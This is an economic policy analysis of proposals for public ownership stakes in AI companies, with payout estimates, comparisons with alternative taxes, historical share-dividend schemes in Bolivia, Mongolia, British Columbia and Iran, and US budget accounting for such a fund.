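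A 50% stake could pay a noticeable amount. If the companies are worth $14 trillion, as its sponsor estimates, the fund in S. 4825 would pay $824 a person at a 4% payout rate. It would match Alaska's cheque if their value rose to $20.4 trillion. Paying $12,000 a person would require companies worth nearly three times the US stock market. A 5% payout rate would reduce the assets needed by a fifth, but a fund made up mostly of AI shares would probably shrink at that rate.

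The payments are small partly because everyone gets one. In one scenario that Dynan and colleagues analyse, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time. Dividing $32 billion among them would give each about $10,700 a year. The government would then have to decide who had lost a job to AI, which Dynan and colleagues expect to be especially hard because AI affects the whole economy. Congress could cover everyone who is laid off, which would cost more, or only people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs or shrinking occupations.

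### Working forwards from the economy

Share prices reflect guesses about the future, but the size of the economy gives a check that doesn't depend on them. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $32 trillion. If AI companies earned after-tax profits equal to 10% of GDP and paid them all to their owners, a 5% stake would receive $160 billion a year, or about $470 a person, and a 50% stake would receive about $4,700 a person.

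These assumptions are generous. All US corporate profits come to 12.1% of gross domestic income, a measure almost equal to GDP, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. AI companies would have to earn nearly as much as all American companies combined earn today, although some of their profit would come from customers abroad. They would also have to stop using profits to build data centres. If they paid out half their profits, the payments would be $235 and $2,350.

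If the companies' share of the economy stays the same, growth makes the payments larger in dollars but not in relation to other incomes:

**payment ÷ GDP per person = AI profits as a share of GDP × fraction paid out × public share**

With a 5% stake and profits at 10% of GDP, the payment is 0.5% of GDP per person, or about $470 of today's $94,000. If GDP grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, the payment would rise to $4,700, but GDP per person would be $940,000. The payment would buy ten times as much food or clothing as it does today if their prices rose only with general inflation. Housing would be harder to afford, because rents tend to rise with the incomes of other people who want to live in the same place.

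The economy would take about 116 years to grow tenfold at 2% a year, 71 years at 3.3% and 24 years at 10%. Even then, a 5% stake could pay $12,000 a person each year only if AI companies distributed profits equal to about a quarter of GDP. In today's economy, they would have to distribute $82 trillion a year, more than two and a half times GDP.

### What share prices imply

In the running example, the fund would hold $480 billion, $1.3 trillion or $3.2 trillion after ten years with low, middle or high returns. Households would receive nothing during those ten years, and a 4% payout would then be about $56, $153 or $381 a person. With high returns, the average household would receive just under $1,000 a year, or 1.2% of today's median income. If the shares kept returning 15% a year, the fund could pay $12,000 a person after about 35 years, but by then the companies would be worth $2,040 trillion.

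In its June 2026 column on the AI windfall, The Economist estimated that a 3% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each household about $20 a year, or a few hundred dollars in a boom. At the two companies' valuations that month, the stake was worth about $55 billion. A 5% annual payout would have been $2.7 billion, or $8 a person and about $20 a household. For the same stake to pay each household $300 a year, the companies would have to be worth about 15 times as much, or $27 trillion.

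Silicon Canals calculated that 5% of OpenAI, divided equally, would give each household a one-off allocation of about $320 in shares. A 4% annual payout on those shares would be about $13. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) adds Anthropic's planned public benefit fund to Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX shares to American children. Together they equal roughly two days of US paychecks. Diamandis, an investor, expects compounding to make such stakes substantial, but with no payouts and a 15% annual real return, two days' pay would take about 37 years to grow into a year's pay.

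### What economic models find

Dynan and colleagues test how AI might change federal finances over 30 years. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, will grow 1.1% a year. They then add faster growth, combined in four ways with inequality and job losses.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer people in work | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
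|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 39 points of GDP lower |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | none | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | 49 points lower |

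Without the extra growth, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 175%. With it, debt still rises to between 126% and 136% in all four scenarios, so AI growth alone leaves no surplus to send to households. Some of the improvement may not happen, because in the first scenario 30 of the 39 percentage points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and Congress has rarely let that happen for long.

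In the last scenario, a higher tax rate could raise more than a 5% public stake. In today's economy, an extra 35% of GDP would be $11.2 trillion a year, or about $33,000 a person, all going to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15% of it. A 5% public stake in every business that earned this money would bring in at most $1,650 a person. Taxing the same income at 25.9%, the average federal rate for the richest fifth, would raise about $3,600 a person more than the 15% rate does.

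Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become to fund a transfer of 11% of GDP, or $12,000 for each adult. In Nayebi's model, AI can do 42% of tasks and people do the rest. More capable AI raises the income of those who own the automated part of the economy, and the government captures a share of that income after operating costs. The required productivity depends on the size of the transfer and the government's share:

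**productivity needed ∝ (transfer as a share of GDP ÷ public share of AI income)^0.66**

If the government captures 14.5% of AI income, roughly the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, AI has to become 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as automation is today. If it captures 33%, the threshold falls to 3.2 times. For a transfer of 5% of GDP, the thresholds are 3.3 and 1.9 times, respectively. By the same formula, Alaska-sized payments of $1,200 a person would require AI to be about 1.35 times as productive as automation is today at the 14.5% rate.

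A public stake would raise the government's share. If the fund received 5% of what was left after the 14.5% tax, that share would be 18.8%, and AI would have to become about 4.7 times as productive, rather than 5.6 times, to fund the 11% transfer. But the government already spends its tax revenue on other things. If the stake alone had to fund the transfer, AI would have to become about 12.5 times as productive with a 5% stake, or 2.7 times with a 50% stake.

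Nobody can turn these numbers into a date, because there is no agreed measure of AI's productivity across the economy. The main threshold also depends heavily on operating costs, which Nayebi sets at 60% of AI income. Under different cost assumptions, it ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 times. In the model, a market with only a few AI companies makes the transfer easier to fund because their profits are higher, but customers pay higher prices. A public fund with shares in those companies would face the same trade-off.

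*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models households, companies, a government and the rest of the world as automation spreads. In the main simulations, the owners of AI models collect about an eighth of output in rent, meaning income beyond the normal return on their investment. For the US economy, that would be $4 trillion a year. Wossnig calls an eighth the conservative case and thinks the rent could reach a quarter of output or even approach half.

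| Rent as a share of GDP | 5% stake, per person | 50% stake, per person |
|---|---|---|
| An eighth | $590 | $5,900 |
| A quarter | $1,180 | $11,800 |
| Half | $2,350 | $23,500 |

These sums are before tax and would be lower if the owners did not distribute all the rent. A 50% stake could pay close to $1,000 a month if AI rent reached a quarter of GDP, a share twice as large as the profits of all US companies today. A 5% stake would pay less than that even if the rent were half of GDP.

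The simulation also suggests that a public fund is more likely to result from sound public finances than to create them. Governments in it that tax enough run surpluses and use them to build up a fund of shares. A government that promises a basic income on too narrow a tax base falls into debt that grows faster than the economy. The United States, with its large deficit, is starting closer to the second case.

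*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares proposed policies as AI goes from a tool to a replacement for all essential human work. By the last stage, wages make up very little of total income, so policies based on wages stop working. Giving people capital still works, as does a basic income funded by taxes on capital. In the paper's model, most income eventually goes to the owners of computing hardware and robots, which are slower to multiply than software. A fund that held only the developers of AI models could miss much of that income. The running example is better placed because its $16 trillion includes chipmakers and cloud companies.

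### What the Treasury already collects

The 21% federal tax on corporate profits works much like a non-voting stake, because the government receives a fixed share of a company's taxable profit. Dynan and colleagues call it an "implicit ownership position". When a company earns $100 in taxable profit, the Treasury takes $21 and the owners keep $79. A 5% public stake adds a claim on $3.95 of that $79, which the public receives in cash only if the company pays it out.

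Part of that $3.95 would have gone to the Treasury anyway, because some shareholders pay tax on dividends and on gains when they sell. The net new money from a stake is:

**net new money = public payout × (1 − tax rate paid by the owners whose shares the public replaces)**

Dynan and colleagues assume that rich shareholders effectively pay about 9% tax on their gains, because they can put off the tax by not selling and their heirs don't owe tax on gains made before they inherited. After subtracting that lost tax, about $86 of the running example's $94 payment is new money. If the public replaced shareholders who paid the top 23.8% rate every year, only $72 would be new. If it replaced pension funds or university endowments, which mostly pay no tax on gains, almost the whole $94 would be new. The Treasury could lose more if founders donated shares and deducted the gift from their taxable income.

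Households might not keep the whole payment. Alaskans owe federal income tax on their dividend, and a payment that counted as income could reduce a poor family's food aid or health coverage.

Even without a public stake, an AI boom would also bring in more money through existing taxes. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, estimates that if AI pushed GDP growth to 3.3% a year, federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. That is $635 a person, nearly seven times what the running example pays. The government would probably need the money, though, because the Congressional Budget Office forecasts a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year.

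The Yale researchers think revenue should rise more than that. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term gains, and people hold much of their capital in retirement accounts that shelter it from tax. John Iselin, one of the researchers, told Axios that the government "will be leaving a lot of revenue on the table" unless it changes how it taxes capital.

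### Taxes that would raise the same money

A yearly levy on companies' market value can raise the same amount as a stake:

**equivalent levy = public share × payout rate**

An annual levy of 0.2% of companies' value would raise as much as a 5% stake with a 4% payout. On companies worth $16 trillion, it would raise $32 billion a year, or $94 a person, without the government owning any shares. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have proposed a levy at this rate on listed companies across the G20, a group of large economies, and would let companies pay in new shares.

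Larger levies could pay noticeable amounts. In *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, suggests a 1% yearly levy on the largest technology companies to fund investment accounts for children, and later 0.5% a year on every business worth more than about $5 billion until the payments reach 5% of its equity. He also describes an older proposal by Sam Altman for 2.5% a year, payable in shares. That rate equals a 5% payout on the 50% share in S. 4825.

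| Yearly levy | Value it applies to | Raised in a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $16 trillion of AI companies | $32 billion | $94 |
| 1% | $16 trillion of AI companies | $160 billion | $470 |
| 2.5% | $16 trillion of AI companies | $400 billion | $1,180 |
| 0.5%, for ten years | $60 trillion, the whole S&P 500 | $300 billion | $880 |

These figures assume that share prices don't fall, but investors would pay less for companies that owed the levy every year. If investors want 4% of a company's value in cash each year, a 0.2% levy lowers the price by about 5%, almost the same loss as giving up a 5% stake. A 2.5% levy lowers it by 38%, which cuts annual revenue from $400 billion to about $246 billion, or $724 a person.

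Companies may also not have the cash to pay the levy. At the December share price, a 0.2% levy would take about $3 billion a year from Anthropic, nearly half of its free cash flow at its early 2026 rate. OpenAI would owe $1.7 billion in a year when it expects to use up $45 billion. Paying in shares would solve that problem but turn the levy into a slowly growing stake. If a company handed over 2.5% in new shares every year and the fund kept them, the public would own half of the company after about 27 years.

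A higher profits tax would be simpler than a public stake. Raising the tax rate from 21% to 25% for the same companies would collect about as much as a 5% stake that received its full share of profits in cash, because 5% of after-tax profits equals about four points on the tax rate. Matching a 50% stake would take a rate of about 60%. If Congress raised the rate for all companies, each point would bring in about $14 billion a year, based on the Congressional Budget Office's 2024 estimate. Four points would raise about $160 a person, more than the $94 in the running example.

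A profits tax collects little from companies that are still losing money, and deductions for investment can keep a profitable company's tax bill low for years. Shares gain value during those years because buyers expect later profits. The tax still collects from whichever companies succeed.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Bruce Schneier (2026) prefer taxes because a government that owns shares in AI companies gains when the companies do. They expect such a government to loosen regulation, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and users, and promote AI even where it is a poor choice. Norway, for example, has in their view been slow to act on climate change because it depends on oil companies. They would raise money from an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, and influence the industry through publicly run AI models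 that private companies would have to match. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that performs worse than the leading commercial models but is more transparent.

A public stake would create a conflict of interest, but the tax on profits already creates some of it, because the Treasury gains 21 cents for every dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would raise that to about 25 cents. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents, and voters who received a yearly cheque would have their own reason to oppose rules that lowered AI profits.

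Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest another way to raise money: taxes on consumption, which they expect to become a main source of government revenue if AI displaces workers. US consumers spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a 10% tax on all of it would raise about $2.1 trillion, or $6,200 a person. Most countries exempt some goods and services, which can halve the revenue. Households would also pay the tax themselves, so only those who spent less than average would come out ahead.

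### If wages fall or companies leave

About 85% of US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, according to The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good*. Some of that is tax on investment income, but most of it depends on wages. Advocates of public ownership worry that if wages fell, revenue would fall just as more people needed help.

The size of that loss depends on how the government taxes the income that replaces wages. Suppose a tenth of US wages, $1.2 trillion a year, became profit. If the average federal tax on that money fell from 20.6% to 15%, the government would lose about $67 billion a year. The $32 billion from the running example would cover less than half of that loss. But if AI mostly replaced low-paid workers, whose federal income tax rates are often below those on capital, the loss could be small.

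If income shifted from wages to profits, a public stake would automatically collect part of the shift. Congress would not have to raise taxes at a time when owners of capital had become richer and more powerful. Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would last longer than a tax rate, because Congress can change a rate with a narrow majority, while selling a public stake would face more political and legal obstacles. Under S. 4825, however, Congress would still have to approve the payments each year, so they could stop even if the fund kept its shares.

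A public fund that owned shares would also have an advantage over tax collectors when companies try to avoid tax. Companies usually move patents or reported profits to low-tax countries to leave more money for shareholders, and the fund would be a shareholder.

That protection is worth much more with a large stake. If a company earns $100 and moves all of it to a country with a 9% tax rate, the Treasury loses $21 in tax. A fund with a 5% stake can claim $4.55 of the remaining $91, while a fund with a 50% stake can claim $45.50. Ignoring the tax that shareholders pay, the government would need a stake of about 23% to make up the loss.

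Gardels doubts that AI companies would leave over a levy, because they have invested so much in the United States and he doesn't expect them to find Europe or China an attractive alternative. Wossnig's simulation suggests that countries that import AI face the greater risk. Their businesses pay licence fees to foreign owners, and corporate, robot and computing taxes leave most of that money untaxed. A tax on AI sales within the country, or on the fees as they leave, would raise revenue from it.

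A fund would also need access to the right companies. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held firms own 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. A fund that bought only listed shares would miss any gains made before a company went public. Stakes donated by private companies such as OpenAI would avoid that problem.

Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* warns that if a basic income arrives only after the labour market has collapsed, the people who need it will have little power to ensure that it is adequate and lasts. Shares handed over now would already be publicly owned. Trammell and Ho describe this fear as possibly "too fatalistic", since nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. The United States spends about $1.6 trillion a year on Social Security, 50 times the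 $32 billion from a 5% stake in the running example, and pays for it mainly with a tax on wages.

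## Earlier schemes that promised households income from company shares

In 1997 Bolivia tried to pay its older people from company shares, but in 2008 it switched to a tax. Mongolia, Iran and the Canadian province of British Columbia have also handed out shares in particular companies, or cash that those companies had yet to earn. Most households got far less from the shares than politicians had led them to expect.

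### Bolivia

In the mid-1990s Bolivia brought private investors into its largest state companies, which ran oil and gas, electricity, telephones, railways and the national airline. The investors put new money into each company in return for about half of its shares. Most of the remaining shares went into a fund for everyone who was over 21 at the end of 1995. Under the 1996 pension law, *Ley 1732*, income from those shares would fund a yearly payment, the Bonosol, to each of these people from the age of 65 for life. The first payment, in 1997, was $248. That was 27% of Bolivia's income per person, according to Müller's *The political economy of universal pensions in Bolivia* (2016).

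The forecast behind the $248 was wrong on every important number. In *Evaluación de la sostenibilidad del pago del Bonosol*, a study from the government's policy unit, Gamboa Rivera (2006) compares the forecast with the actual results.

| | Forecast for 1997 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 295,000 | 364,000 |
| Value of the fund | $1,675 million | $1,520 million |
| Yearly return on the shares, in dollars | about 10% | under 5% |
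| Cost of the payments | $73 million | $94 million |
| Dividends received | – | $45 million |

Some of the extra claimants had lied about their age or lived abroad, and the population statistics were poor. But paying only the expected number of claimants would still have cost $28 million more than the dividends brought in, so low dividends explain more than half of the gap.

The private companies that managed the fund borrowed the missing $48 million from Bolivian banks. They pledged the fund's shares as security and paid 11.25% to 11.75% interest. Most of the loans were due within a year. For 1998 the managers expected $35 million in dividends, against $106 million in costs and $56 million owed to the banks. The law let them sell shares, but the shares were not listed on a stock exchange and nobody knew what price they would sell for. The pension regulator told the managers to use workers'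 accident and disability premiums instead, but they refused.

A new government stopped the Bonosol in January 1998. Its replacement, the Bolivida, paid $60 a year to a smaller group, starting in December 2000. The dividends covered these payments without loans or share sales.

Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, the president who had created the Bonosol, won office again in 2002 after promising to bring it back. The new payment was 1,800 bolivianos a year, then about $240. Dividends fell short again, so the government made workers' retirement accounts buy some of the fund's shares at the price investors had paid in the 1990s. The accounts had been earning more than 8% a year, while the companies earned about 3% of that price, so workers were subsidising the Bonosol out of their own pensions. The government ended the purchases after workers and pension managers protested, but the accounts had already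 bought a twelfth of the fund.

Gamboa Rivera calculated that the fund could pay each eligible person only about 700 bolivianos a year for life. At 1,800, it would run out between 2019 and 2022, and at least half of those people would lose coverage. To avoid that, the fund would need a real return of 9–11% a year, at least double what the companies had earned.

In 2006 Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, nationalised oil and gas and moved the Bonosol fund's most profitable shares to the state energy company. By mid-2007 the fund had received $36 million in dividends, while the Bonosol cost about $100 million a year. The finance minister promised to cover the difference from the energy company's surplus, but the energy minister wanted the company to keep the money.

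Company dividends had been a poor way to fund the Bonosol. In February 2008 a new pension, the Renta Dignidad, replaced it, funded mainly by a tax on oil and gas that Bolivia had introduced in 2005. The government lowered the qualifying age to 60 and raised the standard payment to 2,400 bolivianos, and the number of recipients rose from 493,000 to 753,000. By 2015 most recipients were getting the equivalent of $460 a year. A 2011 survey that Müller cites found poverty 13.5 percentage points lower among households that received the pension than among households whose oldest member was just too young for it.

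The tax also had a weakness, since its revenue rose and fell with gas income. In January 2026 the government added 150 bolivianos a month, for one year, for recipients with no other pension. Under Gaceta Oficial's *Decreto Supremo N° 5516* (2026), the money would come from foreign financing or the general treasury. Brújula Digital, a Bolivian news site, reported that the government had arranged a loan from the Inter-American Development Bank for its social protection programme.

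### Mongolia

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tugrugs from the country's mineral wealth, and the other promised 1.5 million. The two parties then governed together, and in 2010 they set up the Human Development Fund to collect mining revenue. The fund paid each person 21,000 tugrugs a month, about $16, until 2012. These amounts, and most of the history that follows, are from the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*.

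In 2012 the fund spent up to 18% of all government revenue, about twice what it collected. Some of the difference came from Tavan Tolgoi, a huge coal deposit in southern Mongolia. In July 2011 its state-owned operator, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, took a $350 million advance from the Chinese aluminium producer Chalco, repayable in cash or coal, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending. The news site GoGo Mongolia reported that $250 million of this went through the Human Development Fund to every citizen. Mongolia had about 2.8 million people, so each received roughly $90 before the coal was mined.

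The company then had to mine and deliver the coal while prices were falling. For a time the price was $28 a tonne, at which repaying $350 million would have taken 12.5 million tonnes, before interest. In November 2016 the price rose to $71, which cut that to 4.9 million tonnes. The higher price let the company clear the debt earlier than planned. While the company was still repaying it, the government faced an "immense budget gap", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Developments at Mongolia’s Two Largest Mines Obscure Government’s Pre-Election ‘Go Slow’ Strategy*.

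After the 2012 election, the government ended the payments to all citizens and gave 20,000 tugrugs a month to children only. The Human Development Fund closed in 2016 with debts of 1.071 trillion tugrugs, or about 350,000 for each Mongolian. The government passed those debts to the new fund for saving mining money, which could not start saving until it had cleared them in 2019.

In 2017 Mongolia also needed a $5.5 billion rescue, including $434 million from the IMF (Saker, 2017, *Mongolia Turns the Corner with $5.5 Billion IMF-Led Financing Package*). The cash payments were only part of the reason. Saker, writing for the IMF, blames lower commodity prices, weaker demand from Mongolia's export customers and past policy mistakes.

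In 2011 the government also gave each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the mining company. Together these shares made up a fifth of the company. Citizens could not sell them on a market, but the government bought many of them back. Older people gave up all their shares for 1 million tugrugs just before the 2012 election, students could exchange half of theirs for tuition fees, and before the 2016 election anyone could sell about a third for 300,426 tugrugs.

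The first dividend came in 2020, nine years after the giveaway, and paid 96,480 tugrugs ($34) to each of the roughly one million people who had kept all their shares. One year of the old cash grants had been worth 252,000 tugrugs. Still, the dividend came from a profitable company, which had made nearly 1 trillion tugrugs in 2019. The dividend per share was also about a tenth of the price the government had paid in the buybacks, a high yield. Some holders formed a "1,072 shares" movement, which pressed the company to hold open shareholder meetings and publish more about its results.

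### British Columbia

In 1979 the government of British Columbia offered every resident five free shares, worth C$6 each, rather than a yearly payment. The shares were in the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation, which held sawmills, pulp mills and a stake in a gas pipeline company. Premier Bill Bennett had inherited these assets, several of which the previous government had acquired in rescues. BCBusiness' *1970s* reports that 87% of residents accepted the shares.

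| Date | Price of one original share | Five free shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, issue price | C$6.00 | C$30.00 |
| Peak, soon after trading began | C$9.25 | C$46.25 |
| Autumn 1982 | under C$4 | under C$20 |
| 1984 | under C$3 | under C$15 |
| April 1986 | C$1.28 | C$6.40 |
| June 1997, compulsory buyout | a fraction of a cent | less than 5 cents |

*Howe blamed for loss* (Kennedy, 1986), a news report on an angry shareholder meeting, gives the peak and the 1986 price. The company had just written down its assets by C$500 million because of low commodity prices. *The Provincial Brick* (Columbia Basin Institute of Regional History, 2022) gives the buyout price. Holders had ten years to claim their money, and unredeemed certificates became worthless after June 2007. The institute says families settling a relative's estate still often ask what the shares are worth.

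A resident who took only the free shares could not lose money, and one who sold them at the peak made C$46. Only residents who bought more shares lost money. Each resident could buy up to 5,000 extra shares at C$6 each, and together they spent C$487 million, nearly seven times the C$72 million value of the 12 million free shares. By April 1986 the purchased shares were worth about C$104 million.

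The free shares gave residents little say in how the company was run. In a June 1979 debate in the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979), the minister rejected an amendment that would have let everyone with free shares vote, saying it would be impractical to administer.

### Iran

Iran's Justice Shares reach far more people than the other three schemes. In 2007 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad began giving lower-income households shares in state companies, starting with the poorest. Each person could receive up to 20 million rials' worth (then about $2,200), according to Euromoney's *The role of 'Justice' shares*.

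Holders had to pay for the shares over time through their dividends, according to Financial Tribune's *Justice Share Interest*. When that article appeared, the state still owned 360 trillion rials of the 960 trillion-rial portfolio. Officials promised holders their first dividends from March 2017, about ten years after the scheme began. Holders could not trade their shares until May 2020.

By then about 49 million people held shares in 49 companies, worth $21.8 billion, or around $445 per person, according to the business magazine TRENDS. The shares' value in rials had risen nearly tenfold, but the rial had lost more than 95% of its value against the dollar since 2007. Critics told the magazine that most of the companies made no profit and paid no dividends.

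Financial Tribune reported in about 2022 that dividends had tripled in a year, from 90 trillion rials ($346 million) to about $1 billion. Divided among almost 50 million holders, that is a rise from roughly $7 to $20 each. These averages are based on an official's announcement, and the poorest holders would receive more because they own more shares. The $1 billion was nearly 5% of the portfolio's value, about ten times the dividend yield of the AI companies in the running example. The average payment was still small because so many people shared the money, compared with the $12 that dividends alone would pay each American.

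### How an AI stake would compare

| Scheme | Cash and promise | Size of payment | Who covered the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia's Bonosol | Promise first. Dividends covered about half of the first payment | Fixed at $248 | Banks, then workers' retirement accounts, then a tax on oil and gas |
| Mongolia's Human Development Fund | Promise first. Spending was about twice mining revenue in 2012 | Fixed at 21,000 tugrugs a month | Chalco's advance and other debt, repaid from later mining income |
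| British Columbia's free shares | No cash promised | Value moved with the share price | Nobody. Shareholders took the losses |
| Iran's Justice Shares | Shares first, dividends about ten years later | Moves with company profits | Nobody. Holders waited |

Governments timed payments around elections in both schemes that ran short of cash. Bolivia paid the first Bonosol in May 1997, weeks before a general election that the governing party lost. Mongolia gave its older citizens their 1 million tugrugs just before the 2012 vote. Alaska saved oil money for five years before paying its first dividend. An AI fund could receive $800 billion of shares in a single day, and politicians could start promising cheques before the companies had paid the fund anything.

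S. 4825 would avoid one of Bolivia's mistakes by paying out a percentage of the fund rather than a fixed sum. If Bolivia had used the same 5% rule in 1997, it would have paid out $76 million, or about $209 to each of the 364,000 claimants. Extra claimants would have reduced each payment without raising the total. But dividends would have covered only $45 million of the $76 million. In the running example, dividends would cover only a tenth of the payout.

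An AI fund could raise the rest much more easily, because most of its shares would be listed, while Bolivia's fund managers had no market to sell in. It would lose that advantage if its managers refused to sell, as the Sanders bill would allow them to do.

Congress could also unintentionally turn a percentage payout into a promise of a fixed amount. Sanders's office advertises its plan as paying more than $1,000 a person, and voters may remember that number better than the formula. Suppose Congress promised everyone a flat $118 a year from the $800 billion stake, and the shares then fell as far as they do in Norway's AI crash scenario. A 5% payout would provide only $55 a person, and the Treasury would have to cover the remaining $63, about $21 billion a year in total, unless the fund sold far more of its shares.

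The United States could afford a yearly payment of $118 per person more easily than Bolivia could afford the Bonosol, mainly because the payment would be so small. It is about 0.1% of US GDP per person, while the first Bonosol equalled 27% of Bolivia's income per person. Bolivia could pay a larger sum partly because it paid only older people. If the running example's $40 billion went only to the roughly 61 million Americans aged 65 or over, each would get about $650 a year.

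A government that owns shares for its citizens may also prefer to spend the profits on something other than payments to households. In July 2007 the shareholders of Transredes, a Bolivian pipeline company that Morales had taken out of the fund, put its surplus into infrastructure and paid no dividend. AI companies already make the same choice when they spend their cash on data centres. Households could therefore lose their payment even if the public kept its stake.

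Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan to put AI shares into children's Trump Accounts is closer to what British Columbia did. The value of a child's account would rise and fall with the shares, and neither the companies nor the government would owe the family anything if prices collapsed. Parents can add their own savings to these accounts. If the government's gift encouraged them to buy more AI shares, as many British Columbians bought more shares in their resource company, a crash could cost them much more than the gift was worth.

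Mongolia's mistake would be the hardest for households to notice. An AI company could pay the Treasury several years of dividends in advance, and residents would receive cheques that looked like a return on their shares but were a loan, which they would repay by going without dividends later.

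## Keeping uncertain gains out of the yearly budget

Congress could repeat Mongolia's mistake even without taking an advance from a company if it planned its spending around the price of AI shares. A budget needs recurring funding, which is money the government can expect every year without using up the source. Most of what an $800 billion stake could produce wouldn't be recurring.

### How public accounts record money from a stake

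The US federal budget runs mostly on cash. In its guide to budget concepts for fiscal 2027, the White House (2026) explains that agencies record receipts and spending in full as they occur, and that the federal government, unlike private companies and most states, doesn't separate capital costs from running costs. *Investment Transactions* (2023), part of the Office of Management and Budget's rulebook for federal agencies, requires an agency that buys shares to record the whole price as spending in that year. The agency's balance leaves out the value of the shares because it has already spent the money. The budget counts dividends and sale proceeds when they arrive.

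If the Treasury had bought the $800 billion stake in fiscal 2025, the deficit would have risen from $1.78 trillion to $2.58 trillion. If companies donated the same shares, the deficit would probably stay the same until the fund received a dividend or sold shares. No cash would leave the Treasury, and the federal rule that records gifts as a reduction in spending applies to gifts of money, not shares.

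A tax that companies pay in shares, as in S. 4825, is harder to fit into these categories because taxes normally count as receipts. If the Treasury recorded $7 trillion of shares as tax revenue, that amount alone would exceed the $5.2 trillion the government received from all sources in fiscal 2025, even though the shares would provide no cash to spend.

Little of the value of the government's stakes in other companies reaches the budget. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) counted 30 deals across at least four agencies and found no official list of them. A think tank keeps the most complete public record. In late July the Intel stake was worth $42 billion, up from $8.9 billion, and the gain appeared in no budget document.

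The IMF and the European Union differ from the US most in how their statistics treat share sales. When the US government sells shares, the proceeds reduce its recorded deficit. IMF and EU statistics treat the sale as a swap of one financial asset for another, so the deficit stays the same.

| Money from the stake | US federal budget | IMF and EU statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dividend | Reduces the deficit | Reduces the deficit |
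| Dividend paid out of capital | Reduces the deficit, like any other dividend | Withdrawal of equity, no effect on the deficit |
| Sale of shares | Reduces the deficit | Swap of assets, no effect on the deficit |
| Unrealised gain | Not recorded | Recorded on the balance sheet, no effect on the deficit |

A dividend paid out of capital is called a superdividend. A company can pay one by selling a division, emptying its reserves or passing on money raised from new investors. Suppose a company makes an operating profit of $20 billion, sells a division and pays its owners $50 billion. A fund with 5% of the shares receives $2.5 billion. Under the IMF and EU rules, $1 billion is ordinary income, because it is the fund's share of the year's profit. The other $1.5 billion is a withdrawal of equity, because the fund now owns part of a smaller company.

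AI companies could easily pay superdividends after a flotation, when they hold a lot of cash from new shareholders. Anthropic received $117.6 billion for new shares in November. If it paid a dividend out of that money, a public fund would be receiving other investors' capital and could not expect the same payment the following year.

### Adjusting expected returns for risk

A ten-year budget forecast for a fund needs an assumed rate of return. *Evaluating and Accounting for Federal Investment in Corporate Stocks* (Hamilton, Lucas and Phaup, 2003), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), reports that shares in large US companies returned 7.7% a year after inflation between 1926 and 2000, while long-term Treasury bonds returned 2.2%. A forecast that used both figures would show the government making money by borrowing to buy shares.

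Shares return more on average than government bonds because investors want to be paid for the risk, and a government that owns shares passes that risk to taxpayers and people who receive benefits. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shares return no more than government bonds once a forecaster allows for the risk.

The simplest adjustment is to assume that shares will earn the Treasury rate. OMB does this when it projects the returns of the Railroad Retirement system, a federal pension scheme that Congress allowed in 2001 to invest in shares.

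The assumed growth rate changes the result in the running example. At 5% growth, the $800 billion stake reaches $1.30 trillion in ten years. If a forecaster discounts that to today at a Treasury rate of 2.5% after inflation, the stake appears to be worth $1.02 trillion now, $218 billion more than the shares' market price. If the forecaster instead assumes 2.5% growth, the stake reaches $1.02 trillion in ten years and is still worth $800 billion today. Dynan and colleagues warn that a forecast without this adjustment could lead policymakers to make tax and spending decisions they would regret if returns disappointed.

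Federal loans show how much accounting for risk can change a budget estimate. Under a 1990 law, agencies convert future loan repayments into today's money at Treasury rates. CBO also publishes a fair-value estimate using the higher rates private lenders would charge. It calls the difference between the rates a risk premium.

CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects that new loans and guarantees that year will save the government $15.3 billion by the standard method. For 2026, a table in National Taxpayers Union's *Hidden Liabilities* shows the same loans saving the government $11.5 billion by the standard method and costing it $48.4 billion at fair value, in 2023 dollars. The two figures differ by about $60 billion because fair value includes the price of risk.

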